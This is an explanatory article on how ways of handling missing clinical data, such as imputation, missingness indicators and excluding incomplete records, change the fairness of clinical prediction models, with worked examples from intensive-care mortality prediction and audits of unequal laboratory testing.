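# How Handling of Missing Data Affects the Fairness of Clinical Prediction Models

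## Missing values, ways of handling them, and what counts as a fair model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's record to estimate how likely the patient is to have a disease now or to suffer some event later. Well-known examples are QRISK, which estimates the future risk of cardiovascular disease, and EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death shortly after heart surgery. Developers build these models from the records of past patients, which have gaps, such as a cholesterol test that was never done or a family history left blank. Many modelling methods cannot handle missing values, so the developer has to choose what to do about them, and that choice can change how well the model works for one group of patients compared with another.

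Intensive care provides a running example. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, used data on 36,296 adults who had survived at least 24 hours in intensive care. The data came from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital stays in Boston. The researchers took each patient's latest result for each of 67 laboratory tests from those first 24 hours and trained a model to predict death within the following seven days. A hospital could use the predictions to decide who gets priority care. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each test result by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. It needs all 67 results, but the average patient had results for only about 40 of the tests.

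### Why the values are missing

Clinical data can be missing because a machine failed, a patient refused a question or stopped coming back, or a doctor didn't order a test (Austin, White and colleagues, 2021, *Missing Data in Clinical Research*). When a laboratory result is missing, it is usually because the doctor didn't order the test. Doctors order tests to answer a question about a particular patient, so who has results depends on who looked ill. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of test results at a university hospital, counts this among its own sources of bias, because testing becomes more frequent as disease gets worse and clinicians often order a test when they already suspect something. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Patients in class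 4 of the anaesthetists' scale of physical health (severe, life-threatening illness) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in class 1 (healthy).

A missing value often means that a clinician saw no cause for concern. It can also mean that the patient had poor access to care, that testing guidelines overlooked people like them, or that the clinician's expectations were wrong. These causes can all vary by race, sex and insurance.

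Statisticians use "missingness" to mean both the pattern of missing values across patients' records and the process that produced it. They classify it by what the absence of a value depends on.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if their absence has nothing to do with the patient, as when a laboratory drops a blood sample.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the probability that a value is missing depends only on recorded information. The name is misleading, because some groups can be missing far more values than others. *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) illustrates this with simulated blood pressures. Young people without cardiovascular disease have an average systolic pressure of 110 and an 80% chance that the reading is missing, while older people with the disease average 135 and have a 10% chance.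 Young people with the disease and older people without it fall in between. If all four groups are the same size, the recorded pressures average about 126 and the missing ones about 117, so the recorded values overestimate the overall average. But within each group the recorded and missing values have the same distribution, so age and disease status, which are both recorded, explain the whole difference.

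Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if whether a value is absent depends on the value itself or on something nobody recorded. Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example is body mass index in primary care. A doctor is more likely to weigh a patient who looks overweight, so even among patients of the same age, sex and medical history, whether a weight is on file can depend on the weight itself. In intensive care, a doctor might order a test for lactate, which is a marker of poor circulation, because the patient's skin looks mottled, but not record the mottling.

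Recorded data can provide evidence against MCAR, for instance if older patients have more missing values, but they cannot distinguish MAR from MNAR. Suppose that 60 of 100 otherwise similar patients have a lactate result, averaging 2, and the other 40 have none. The missing values might also average 2, which fits MAR, or 1, which means MNAR, and the recorded data would be the same in both cases. Only clinical knowledge of how doctors order the test can help decide between them, and this knowledge is harder to apply when more variables have missing values. According to *Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*, MAR is a stricter condition than researchers generally appreciate when several variables have missing values. In the running example, 67 variables can have them.

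This is less of a problem for prediction than it sounds. The MAR condition comes from research that estimates quantities, such as how much a raised creatinine level increases the risk of death. A prediction model only has to give a good probability from the information available. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) reviews proofs that some methods approach the best achievable predictions under any of the three types of missingness as the amount of data grows. Small groups of patients may benefit less from this result because they have the least data.

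### The options

The simplest way to handle missing data is to exclude patients with incomplete records. Complete-case analysis keeps only patients with no missing value in the variables needed, which would probably leave hardly anyone in the running example. A completeness filter is a looser rule that admits patients to a dataset only if their records contain certain data or span a certain time, such as the required 24 hours in intensive care.

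Imputation means replacing a missing value with an estimated one. The crudest form is single-value substitution, which gives every patient without a lactate result the same lactate value. Median substitution uses the median of the recorded values, and other versions use the mean or a normal result. The developer can also compute the value separately for different groups, such as Black and non-Black patients, which is one form of group-specific imputation.

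Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) predicts each incomplete variable from all the others. It first fills the gaps with rough guesses. It then fits a regression for each incomplete variable in turn and replaces the guesses with random draws around the regression's predictions, usually repeating this for five to 20 rounds. Repeating the whole procedure gives several completed datasets, and the differences between them reflect how uncertain the filled-in values are.

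A missingness indicator is an extra yes/no variable that tells the model whether a value was recorded. It helps when the fact that a value is missing is informative. In an example from Catoire and colleagues, a patient with a brain injury may be unable to say whether they take blood thinners, so a blank in that field signals a higher chance of brain injury. Developers often combine indicators with imputation. For example, the hospital-mortality models in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) replace missing values with the median and include an indicator for each variable filled in this way.

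Finally, some models can handle missing values without imputation. Certain tree-based algorithms learn during training which branch to send a patient down when a value is missing. Pattern submodels use a separate prediction model for each combination of available variables, but there can be too many combinations to model. As Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, P variables give 2 to the power P possible models, which is about 1.5 × 10²⁰ for 67 tests. Real datasets contain far fewer patterns, but some patterns have very few patients. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), which uses an index of accumulated bodily stress, had 16 patterns with between one and 243 patients in each.

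### Measuring performance in two groups

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, counted 62 fairness measures in 41 studies. Most of these measures compare an ordinary performance measure between groups, so it helps to work through the ordinary measures on one set of numbers.

Suppose a hospital runs the seven-day mortality model on 600 patients from each of two groups, A and B. Both groups have the same mix of illness and the same number of deaths, but doctors ordered fewer tests for group B, and the developer filled in the missing results with typical values. Sick patients in B therefore look healthier than they are. For simplicity, assume the model gives each of them half their true risk.

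| Illness | Patients in each group | Died within 7 days | Survived | Predicted risk, group A | Predicted risk, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 400 | 20 | 380 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Moderate | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 10% |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 20% |
| All | 600 | 80 | 520 | 13.3% on average | 6.7% on average |

The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Each group has 80 × 520 = 41,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in 26,000 pairs, and the two patients tie in 11,600. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 31,800 / 41,600, or 0.76, for both A and B.

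A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed outcome rates. The predicted risks add up to 80 deaths in group A and 40 in group B. In each group 80 patients died, so the model underestimates group B's risk by half.

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model does not flag, and it depends on the threshold for flagging. If the hospital flags everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, it flags 200 patients in group A and misses 20 of the 80 who die, an FNR of 25%. In group B it flags 100 patients and misses 40 of the 80 who die, an FNR of 50%. The 300 flagged patients are the quarter of all 1,200 with the highest predicted risk, so a hospital with priority beds for a quarter of its patients would get the same result. Jeanselme and colleagues based the FNR on capacity in this way, with priority care for 30% of patients.

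A performance gap is a measure's value in one demographic group minus its value in the rest of the patients. For group B, the AUC gap is zero and the FNR gap is 25 percentage points. A positive gap means the model performs better for the group when the measure is AUC and worse when it is FNR.

A model can have equal AUCs in two groups but twice the false negative rate in one of them, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients within a group. Halving every risk in a group does not change that ranking. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model for ovarian tumours. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but even a woman who almost certainly has cancer then falls below the threshold for advanced surgery. *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* (2020)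 gives a lending example in which an equal-AUC condition holds, yet a lender would reject twice as many creditworthy people from one group as from the other.

### What counts as fair

A fair model can have unequal FNRs. Suppose a third group, C, has milder illness, with 500 patients at 5% risk and 100 at 20%, and the model gets every one of these risks right. Of the 45 patients in C who die, the hospital flags 20, so the FNR is 56%, which is worse than in group B, where the model was wrong about everybody. The FNR is high because most of C's deaths occur among the many patients whose true risk is below the threshold. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that differences in error rates generally reflect how risk is spread within each group more than the quality of the decisions. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated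 evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, agree that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally across groups that differ in health.

This objection is strong when someone calls a model unfair based only on that model's FNR gap. It is much weaker when two ways of handling missing values are compared on the same patients. The mix of illness is the same in both tests, so if group B's FNR rises, the handling of missing values is the likely cause, though chance is the other possible cause, especially in a small group. Methods that exclude people are the exception, because they can change who is in the test.

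A gap can also shrink because one group's predictions get worse. Suppose the developer of the model in the table switches to a method that halves group A's predicted risks as well. A's FNR rises to 50%, and the FNR gap falls from 25 points to zero. Twenty more dying patients in group A go unflagged, and no one in group B is better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and they propose requiring models to reach minimum rates rather than just equal ones. Matos and colleagues likewise prefer a minimum acceptable performance for every group to parity regardless of its effects. They also note that AUCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from AUCs of 0.70 and 0.60, although the gap is the same size. So it seems wise to look at each group's own figures first, including calibration, and to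 treat the gap as a supplement.

Few studies check whether two pipelines (the whole chain of steps from raw records to predictions) that differ only in how they handle missing values can perform equally well overall and still treat groups differently. Jeanselme and colleagues found such a case in the intensive care data. The model's overall AUC was 0.745 when they filled each gap with the average of all patients, and 0.744 when they used separate averages for Black and non-Black patients. Yet with the first method the model missed a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among non-Black patients, and with the second it missed a larger share. A developer comparing only the overall AUCs would not have noticed this reversal. Chance could account for some of it, because the test set had only about 3,600 patients and the Black patients who died must have been a small fraction of them.

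## Finding out whose data are missing and why

A developer who knows why values are missing can choose a more sensible method for handling them, so the work starts with an audit. The developer counts which patients have which results, checks whether equally ill patients are equally likely to have them, and asks clinicians how they decide which tests to order. Several research groups have done parts of this with hospital data. They found mostly modest differences between demographic groups, some in the opposite direction from what people tend to expect.

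### Counting results by group and by outcome

For each variable, the developer calculates the share of patients with a recorded value, separately for each demographic group and for patients with and without the outcome. The comparison by outcome can show whether a missing value is itself a sign of higher or lower risk.

Counting how many times staff measured each value is also useful. A patient with one creatinine result and a patient with six both have creatinine data, but the single result may be 20 hours old when the model uses it.

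Jeanselme and colleagues made both counts for their intensive care patients. The table gives the averages for the first day after admission.

| Patients | Laboratory orders | Different tests with a result, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.24 | 40.94 |
| Not Black | 5.86 | 40.52 |
| Women | 5.54 | 40.75 |
| Men | 6.03 | 40.41 |
| Public insurance | 5.67 | 40.46 |
| Private insurance | 6.11 | 40.75 |
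| Died within the prediction period | 7.57 | 37.22 |
| Survived it | 5.68 | 40.80 |

Black patients had about 11% fewer test orders than other patients, women had 8% fewer than men, and publicly insured patients had 7% fewer than privately insured ones. But the groups had results for a similar number of the 67 tests, and Black patients and women had results for slightly more. A developer who counted only missing values would have concluded that the groups had equally good data.

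The mortality model uses each patient's latest result for each test, so fewer orders mean older results. The effect is probably small for most patients. If doctors spread their orders evenly over the day, Black patients would have an order every 4.6 hours and other patients every 4.1. The half-hour difference matters more for patients who are getting worse quickly.

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, even the 0.3 tests between the insurance groups. With 36,296 patients, almost any difference would be, so the developer should look at the size of a difference before its p-value.

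The last two rows are the most surprising. Patients who died had a third more orders than survivors, which fits the usual finding that sicker patients have more data. Jeanselme and colleagues note that doctors may have been monitoring them more closely. But the patients who died, whom the model is supposed to find, had results for fewer different tests, so 44% of their 67 values were blank, compared with 39% for survivors. Perhaps doctors kept repeating a few urgent tests and skipped the rest.

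### Comparing patients who are equally ill

Raw rates of missing data reflect both how doctors test each group and how ill each group is. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 80% of severely ill patients and 40% of everyone else, regardless of group. If half of group A is severely ill but only a quarter of group B, then 60% of A and 50% of B will have a result. This gap of 10 percentage points comes from the difference in illness, since doctors tested equally ill patients at the same rate.

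To separate the two, the developer can fit a regression that predicts whether a patient has a result at all:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × group + c × severity + d × age + …

Here p is the probability that the patient has a result, and "group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds of having a result. Raising the constant e to the power b gives the odds ratio, which is the odds for a member of the group divided by the odds for an otherwise similar patient outside it. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

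Matching serves the same purpose without a formula. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) studied emergency department visits at two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Michigan. They paired visits by Black patients with visits by White patients who had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a nurse's rating of how urgent the case is.

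Before matching, 69.6% of White patients in Boston had a complete blood count, compared with 60.5% of Black patients. After matching, the figures were 63.0% and 61.3%, so the gap fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. Most of the original gap came from differences between the White and Black patients who visited the hospital. For example, White patients were typically nine years older.

Matching reversed the gap in testing for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. White patients were tested more often before matching, but among matched patients, 19.3% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients were tested. The matched results in Michigan were similar for both tests. Matching excludes patients who have no counterpart, so the Boston comparison leaves out people with unusual combinations of age and complaint. It kept about half of the Black patients'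 visits and a fifth of the White patients'.

The gap can also depend on the part of the hospital. In *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions*, Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues (2024) studied 3.7 million hospital encounters in four US states in which patients went home with a diagnosis that only described a symptom, such as chest pain or fainting. They checked whether each patient had received a related procedure, such as a CT scan or a stress test, and adjusted for insurance, neighbourhood income and hospital.

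Among people discharged from the emergency department, the odds ratio for having a test was 0.74 for Black patients compared with White patients. If 35% of White patients had a test, about 28% of Black patients would have had one. The odds ratio was 0.92 for patients who stayed for observation and 1.00 for those admitted as inpatients. So a developer building a model for inpatients shouldn't assume that a gap seen in the emergency department also exists among inpatients, or that the lack of a gap among inpatients means there is none in the emergency department.

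Lactate, one of the two key diagnostic tests for septic shock, is the best-studied case in intensive care. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025) examined lactate testing in 15,601 adults with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjusting for illness severity, other diseases and the type of admission, they found that testing mostly did not differ by race, sex or English proficiency, although they had expected it to.

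Black patients were slightly more likely than White patients to have a lactate result on the first day, with an odds ratio of 1.19 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.34). If 70% of White patients had one, about 74% of Black patients would. The intervals for Asian patients, Hispanic patients, women and people with limited English all included 1. This first-day result needs some caution because the paper's table of baseline characteristics lists a day-1 lactate for all 15,601 patients, even though the study examined which patients lacked one.

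The researchers also counted how many times a day staff measured lactate in intensive care. Racial differences were too small to distinguish from chance, but women had 6% fewer measurements than comparable men (interval 2% to 10% fewer), and privately insured patients had 7% more than others. As in the table of orders above, the groups differ more in how often staff repeat a test than in whether they do it at all.

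Much of this evidence comes from one Boston hospital, whose records make up the MIMIC databases used in the mortality model, the lactate study and half of the emergency department study. Practices at other hospitals could be quite different, so developers have good reason to run the audit on their own data.

Adjusting for severity can hide unequal testing. SOFA, the usual severity score in intensive care, grades how badly six organ systems are failing, partly from laboratory results. If researchers treat an organ without a result as healthy, as they often do, an undertested patient gets too low a score and seems to have needed fewer tests. Triage scores can also mislead. Ellenbogen and colleagues cite strong evidence that triage staff rate Black patients as less urgent than clinically similar White patients, so two patients with the same score may not be equally ill. For this reason, Chang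 and colleagues repeated their analysis without the triage score, and the results barely changed. They also compared patients with the same admission status, which narrowed some gaps, but warned that this was not reassuring because White patients were more likely to be admitted. It seems sensible to fit the model with and without any adjustment variable that staff judgement could have influenced, and to report both results.

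### Three ways the gaps arise

A developer who has found a gap in the data still needs to know what caused it. Jeanselme and colleagues describe three mechanisms, using a hypothetical patient for whom one piece of information, such as a symptom, is always recorded and one test result may be missing.

Some patients miss tests because they have limited access to care. If a patient's insurance doesn't cover an annual check-up, the record has no check-up data, and a long journey to the hospital or inflexible working hours can have the same effect. Whether the data are missing then depends on the patient's circumstances. If the record contains those circumstances, for instance as insurance type and home address, the data are MAR. If it doesn't, and they also affect the patient's health, the data are MNAR.

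Some test results are missing because testing guidelines were based on other groups of patients. Researchers have historically studied cardiovascular disease mainly in men, skin cancer mainly in people with lighter skin, and autism mainly in males. Guidelines based on that research tell doctors to test when they see the signs typical of the groups studied, so a doctor who follows them exactly will miss more of the sick patients in other groups. Because the decision to test depends on signs in the record, the test results are missing at random (MAR).

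That label understates the problem, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a guideline tells staff to measure troponin in patients who report chest pain. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who come to the hospital, 100 men and 100 women are having a heart attack. Chest pain is the main symptom for 80 of those men but only 50 of those women. Another 90 men and 90 women have chest pain for some other reason.

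Staff therefore test 170 men and 140 women. Of the 830 untested men, 20 (2.4%) are having a heart attack, compared with 50 (5.8%) of the 860 untested women. A woman with a blank troponin field is thus more than twice as likely to be having a heart attack as a man with one. Nobody without chest pain has a troponin result, so although the data are MAR, they contain no examples from which to learn what the missing values look like.

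**Tests ordered on suspicion.** As in the example of the patient with mottled skin, doctors often order a test because of something they don't write down, so the data are MNAR. Jeanselme and colleagues call this confirmation bias and cite research in which the existence of a test predicted the outcome better than its result did. The effect can differ between groups if the same illness looks different in them, or if doctors recognise it less readily in some of them. A missing lactate result is then much less reassuring for one group than for another.

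The same dataset can have values missing for all three reasons. A patient may lack a cholesterol result because of poor insurance, a troponin result because the guideline didn't call for the test, and a lactate result because the doctor wasn't worried.

### Unequal gaps without unequal treatment

In the troponin example, staff applied the same rule to everyone, regardless of sex. The gap arose because sex affects symptoms, and staff used symptoms to decide whom to test. Group membership can also affect whose data are missing through the rate of disease, the reason for admission, or the hospital a patient lives near.

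In the lactate study, patients whose admission was planned had 1.7 times as many lactate measurements per day as patients whose admission was unplanned, possibly because many of them had come for major surgery with a fixed schedule of tests. Admission was planned for 20.0% of White patients and 11.1% of the others. Suppose that, regardless of race, patients average one measurement a day if their admission was unplanned and 1.7 if it was planned. White patients would then average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.14 measurements a day, and the other patients would average 0.889 × 1 + 0.111 × 1.7 = 1.08, about 5% fewer. This gap is almost as large as the one between women and men in the same study, and it would exist even if doctors ignored race.

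The adjusted gap in missing data between groups is evidence about why the data differ, and a developer might use it to raise a concern with the hospital about how staff order tests. The raw gap shows the difference in how much data the model will actually have for each group. If one group has 5% fewer measurements, the model will have less data for that group even if the adjusted odds ratio is 1.

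### Asking how clinicians order tests

A developer can't determine from the recorded data alone which of the three mechanisms is at work, just as they can't distinguish MAR from MNAR. Jeanselme and colleagues stress that the smaller number of orders for Black patients in their own table could reflect the patients' medical conditions, their access to care or their doctors' expectations. Zamanian, von Kleist and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Missingness Scenarios for Observational Health Data*, argue that analysts should identify the typical situations in a healthcare facility that lead to missing data and base their assumptions on them.

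The average intensive care patient had results for about 40 different tests from fewer than six orders, so doctors order tests in bundles. The developer therefore needs to ask about only a handful of bundles rather than 67 separate tests. For each bundle, it helps to find out whether every patient gets it on admission, whether a written protocol triggers it, and what would make a doctor order it again or decide against it.

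The reason a test result is present or missing can differ from the obvious one. Pradhan and colleagues explain that lactate is often measured as part of a blood gas analysis, so a patient may have a lactate result only because the doctor wanted to check their oxygen, not because of concern about their circulation. Results can also be missing because intensive care doctors increasingly choose not to order tests, to avoid the harm of overtesting.

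The clinicians' answers also determine how far to trust a method for handling the missing data. If every patient gets the bundle on admission, the few missing values probably come from lost or spoiled samples, and the data are close to MCAR. If a protocol triggers the bundle, the developer should make sure that the dataset includes the variables the protocol uses. If doctors order it based on their impression of the patient, adding more data from the record will not make the MAR assumption safe.

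### Gaps that do not look like gaps

An audit that counts blank fields can find laboratory tests that nobody ordered, but it will miss diagnoses that nobody made, because a record normally lists the diseases a patient has and not the ones that doctors have ruled out. A person with undiagnosed diabetes therefore looks the same in the data as a person without diabetes. The audit will also miss gaps in the records of patients who get their care at several clinics, since each clinic's record seems complete but has only part of their history.

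Researchers don't usually know what is missing from a real patient record, or how much. Emily Getzen, Qi Long and three co-authors (2023) therefore removed different amounts of information from real records to imitate patients with different levels of access to care. They then trained models on these incomplete records and compared how well the models predicted disease for Black and White patients.

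The team tried to remove information from medical records realistically, using a method that tended to delete related entries together. Someone whose diabetes has gone unrecorded, for example, probably has no record of insulin either. If a researcher deletes entries at random, the diabetes may disappear while the insulin stays, and the model can work out the diagnosis from what is left.

The models did poorly for patients with less access to care, and missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for White patients. The disparity was strong for models that predicted future diagnoses of high blood pressure and diabetes. Getzen and Long also concluded that methods that ignore the links between entries underestimate the harm. These results are good evidence that less complete records can lead to worse predictions for the people who have them, but weaker evidence of how large the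 difference is in practice. That depends on how closely the simulated gaps resemble the real ones, and nobody has the complete records needed to check.

Outcomes, like predictors, can be missing without being marked as missing. Many models predict a condition that doctors diagnose with a test, and developers often count untested patients as not having it. In the matched Boston visits, Chang and colleagues found that 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, the test for bacteria in the blood. If the two groups have infections equally often, a model trained on these data could wrongly predict a lower risk for Black patients because doctors tested them less often.

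The developer should therefore include the tests that define the outcome in the audit, or choose an outcome that doesn't depend on testing. Jeanselme and colleagues chose death partly because it is less prone to this kind of error than a diagnosis is.

### Whether less testing was wrong

Even a thorough audit doesn't recover the missing values or establish whether a group with fewer tests had too few. The patients Ellenbogen and colleagues studied went home without a specific diagnosis, so the tests they had probably found nothing. White patients may have had scans they didn't need, Black patients may have missed scans that would have found something, or both. Ellenbogen and colleagues consider both possibilities.

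Individual decisions about tests are also hard to judge. *Explaining variations in test ordering in primary care*, a plan for a review, points out that it may only become clear later whether a decision was inappropriate, and that in many cases it never does.

If doctors overtest group A, the patients in group B without results are mostly healthy, and filling in normal values for them does little harm to a prediction model. If doctors instead undertest group B, some of the patients without results are seriously ill, and filling in normal values makes them look healthy.

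One rough check is to compare the results of the patients who were tested. If doctors wait for stronger signs of illness before testing one group, that group's results should be more abnormal. In the lactate study, the median first-day result was 2.5 mmol/L for non-White patients and 2.2 for White patients, which is consistent with a higher threshold for testing non-White patients. But the difference could also arise if non-White patients were sicker on arrival, and the first-day odds ratios show no sign that staff were slower to test them. The two groups had the same median severity score, though that score has the weakness described above.

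The only way to be sure is to measure some of the patients whom doctors would not have tested, for example by running the test on leftover blood from a random sample of them. A hospital could do this, but not a developer who has only old records.

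## Deciding whether to exclude incomplete records

After the audit, the developer has to decide which patients to keep in the dataset. Software can remove patients without the developer noticing. Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues found in *Missing the missing values* (2021) that two popular toolkits for measuring fairness deleted incomplete rows, so the results described only people with complete records.

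### How small gaps add up

Complete-case analysis excludes any patient with a missing value, so each added predictor can exclude more patients. Suppose a model uses ten predictors, and each is missing, independently of the others, for 5% of group A and 10% of group B. Then about 60% of group A (0.95¹⁰) and about 35% of group B (0.90¹⁰) have complete records.

If the dataset has 9,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B, the developer keeps about 5,389 from A and 349 from B. Group B's share of the data falls from 10% to about 6%. With 20 predictors, it would fall below 4%.

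Missing values are rarely independent in practice, because doctors order tests in bundles. If all ten predictors come from one blood sample, the same patients lack all of them. The developer then keeps 95% of A and 90% of B, and B still makes up 9.5% of the data. Most datasets probably fall between independence and complete overlap, so the developer has to count the complete records in each group, because the missing rates of the separate variables don't determine that number.

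Excluding patients who lack a single measurement can remove most of a dataset if doctors take that measurement selectively. *Equiflow* (Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool that tracks how a dataset's make-up changes with each exclusion. The paper tests the tool on a hypothetical study of troponin and death in patients with sepsis and no known heart disease from more than 200 US hospitals. Only 6% of the patients had a troponin result.

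| Group | Patients with sepsis | With a troponin result | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 13,387 | 933 | 7.0% |
| Black | 1,810 | 102 | 5.6% |
| Native American | 143 | 5 | 3.5% |
| Asian | 333 | 10 | 3.0% |
| Hispanic | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |

Excluding incomplete records raised the share of White patients in the data from 78.0% to 85.3% and lowered the share of Hispanic patients from 3.9% to 1.0%. Differences between hospitals may explain some of this change, if the hospitals that often measure troponin treat few Hispanic patients, but the remaining data has the same makeup whatever the cause.

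Other exclusions change a dataset's demographic mix very little. Those in the lactate study left it unchanged. Ellen and colleagues also took 65,366 first stays from a Boston intensive care database and dropped patients who had no creatinine result or stayed less than 12 hours. Because creatinine is a routine test, this removed only 6% of patients, and the shares by sex and insurance barely changed.

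### What completeness filters do to whole databases

Developers who start from a hospital's entire database usually apply completeness filters before looking at individual predictors. Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, measured the effects of 19 such filters on four databases with nearly 12 million patients in total.

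Nine of the filters concern basic facts, such as whether the record has an age and sex, whether it has an address, and whether the patient is in a certain age range. Three require at least one diagnosis, medication or outpatient visit. The other seven require the record to span a minimum time, from one week to six years. The researchers applied each filter separately and compared how many patients remained in each racial and ethnic group, with white patients as the baseline.

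Two of the databases belong to hospital systems, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles and Columbia in New York. The other two hold data from volunteers. All of Us is a US research programme that deliberately recruits underrepresented groups, and UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69. The table gives the share of all patients left by three of the filters.

| Database | Patients | At least one diagnosis | Record spans one year | Record spans six years |
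|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai | 4,031,307 | 41% | 43% | 18% |
| Columbia | 7,121,848 | 72% | 57% | 44% |
| All of Us | 287,012 | 89% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| UK Biobank | 502,364 | 93% | 44% | 43% |

At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters affected Black patients more than white patients by a statistically significant margin, though in a database this large some of these differences may be small. As the required time span grew, every other racial group fell further behind white patients.

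At Columbia, 18 of the 19 filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients most among the groups of known race, and Black patients were the second most affected by 16 of them. The article's abstract describes Black patients as the most affected there, which doesn't match these counts. In UK Biobank, every other group lost more than white participants did, especially people of Black or African origin. But white people make up 94% of that database, and the Black group has only 3,552 participants.

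The pattern was weaker in All of Us. Losses in most groups rose and fell together from filter to filter, which Acitores Cortina and colleagues take as a sign that a diverse and complete dataset is possible. But most groups lost significantly more people than the white group under the same filters, and the Asian group lost the most when the filter required a longer record. The time-span filters are also hard to interpret, because requiring a record of just one week removed 98% of participants. This probably reflects how the database stores observation periods more than how long people had been in care.

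The biggest losses at both hospitals were among patients with no recorded race or ethnicity. Race was missing for 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. A record with little data is likely to lack a race as well as a diagnosis, so filtering for either one tends to exclude the same people. A comparison between racial groups at Columbia therefore covers only 40% of the patients, those with fuller records.

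Excluding incomplete records removes healthy people who rarely need a doctor as well as people who can't easily get care, so the remaining data overrepresent sicker patients.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues counted who was left after each filter but didn't train a model, so their results don't show whether predictions for Black patients would get worse, or by how much. They also applied the filters one at a time. Developers normally combine several, and the losses could then add up, as in the example of the ten predictors, or overlap.

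### Three separate harms

The most obvious harm is that the model is trained on fewer patients. When group B shrinks from 1,000 patients to 349, any estimate that depends on B alone becomes about 1.7 times as uncertain. B also has less influence on a model fitted to everyone, because fitting minimises the average error across all patients, and B now makes up 6% of those patients instead of 10%.

Excluding incomplete records can defeat the purpose of a model. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, work less well on patients with darker skin and can miss dangerously low levels. In *Participant Flow Diagrams for Health Equity in AI Research*, Ellen, Matos and colleagues outline a model to predict when an oximeter has missed a low level. Training it requires patients who also had a blood gas test, which gives the true oxygen level. That requirement cut the share of Black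 patients in their data from 9.1% to 6.1%, so the model would have lost data on the patients it was meant to protect.

The patients who remain may also be unlike the rest of their group. In the creatinine example above, 743 of the 4,006 excluded patients died in intensive care (18.5%), compared with 4,138 of the 61,360 who remained (6.7%). Many of the excluded patients probably died within the first 12 hours. A developer who tracked only sex, age and insurance would have missed the difference in death rates.

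*The impact of different imputation methods on estimates and model performance* describes a model of premature death built from survey data. Dropping incomplete records removed a relatively small part of the cohort but lowered the rate of premature death among those who remained, so people who died early were more likely to have missing data.

Excluding patients with incomplete records from the test set causes a different problem, because it hides errors that will appear when the hospital uses the model. Suppose a model misses 25% of deaths among patients with complete records and 50% among patients with missing values, which the hospital fills in with typical values. These rates are the same in groups A and B. A developer who tests only on complete records will measure an FNR of 25% in both groups and find no difference between them. But if 60% of A and 35% of B have complete records, and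 deaths are equally common among patients with and without missing values, the FNR among all patients is 35% in A and about 41% in B.

Outcomes can be easier to predict for patients with complete data. *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers* covers models that predict who will progress from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. AUCs were modestly higher among patients with complete results than in the full cohort. To check whether imputation caused the gap, the researchers compared two models on the same 1,017 patients with complete spinal fluid results. The model trained with imputed values had an AUC of 0.758 and the model trained only on complete cases had 0.770, a difference that chance could explain. They suspect that the gap comes from differences between the patients.

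### When complete-case analysis does little harm

Complete-case analysis can give correct predictions even when the excluded patients are very different from the rest. The condition is that, among patients with the same predictor values, having a complete record is unrelated to the outcome. Let X stand for the predictors, Y = 1 for a death, and R = 1 for a complete record. By Bayes' theorem,

P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(R = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X)

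The left side is the risk of death that the model learns from complete cases, and P(Y = 1 | X) is the risk it should learn. They are equal when the last fraction is 1, meaning that patients who die are as likely to have complete records as other patients with the same predictors.

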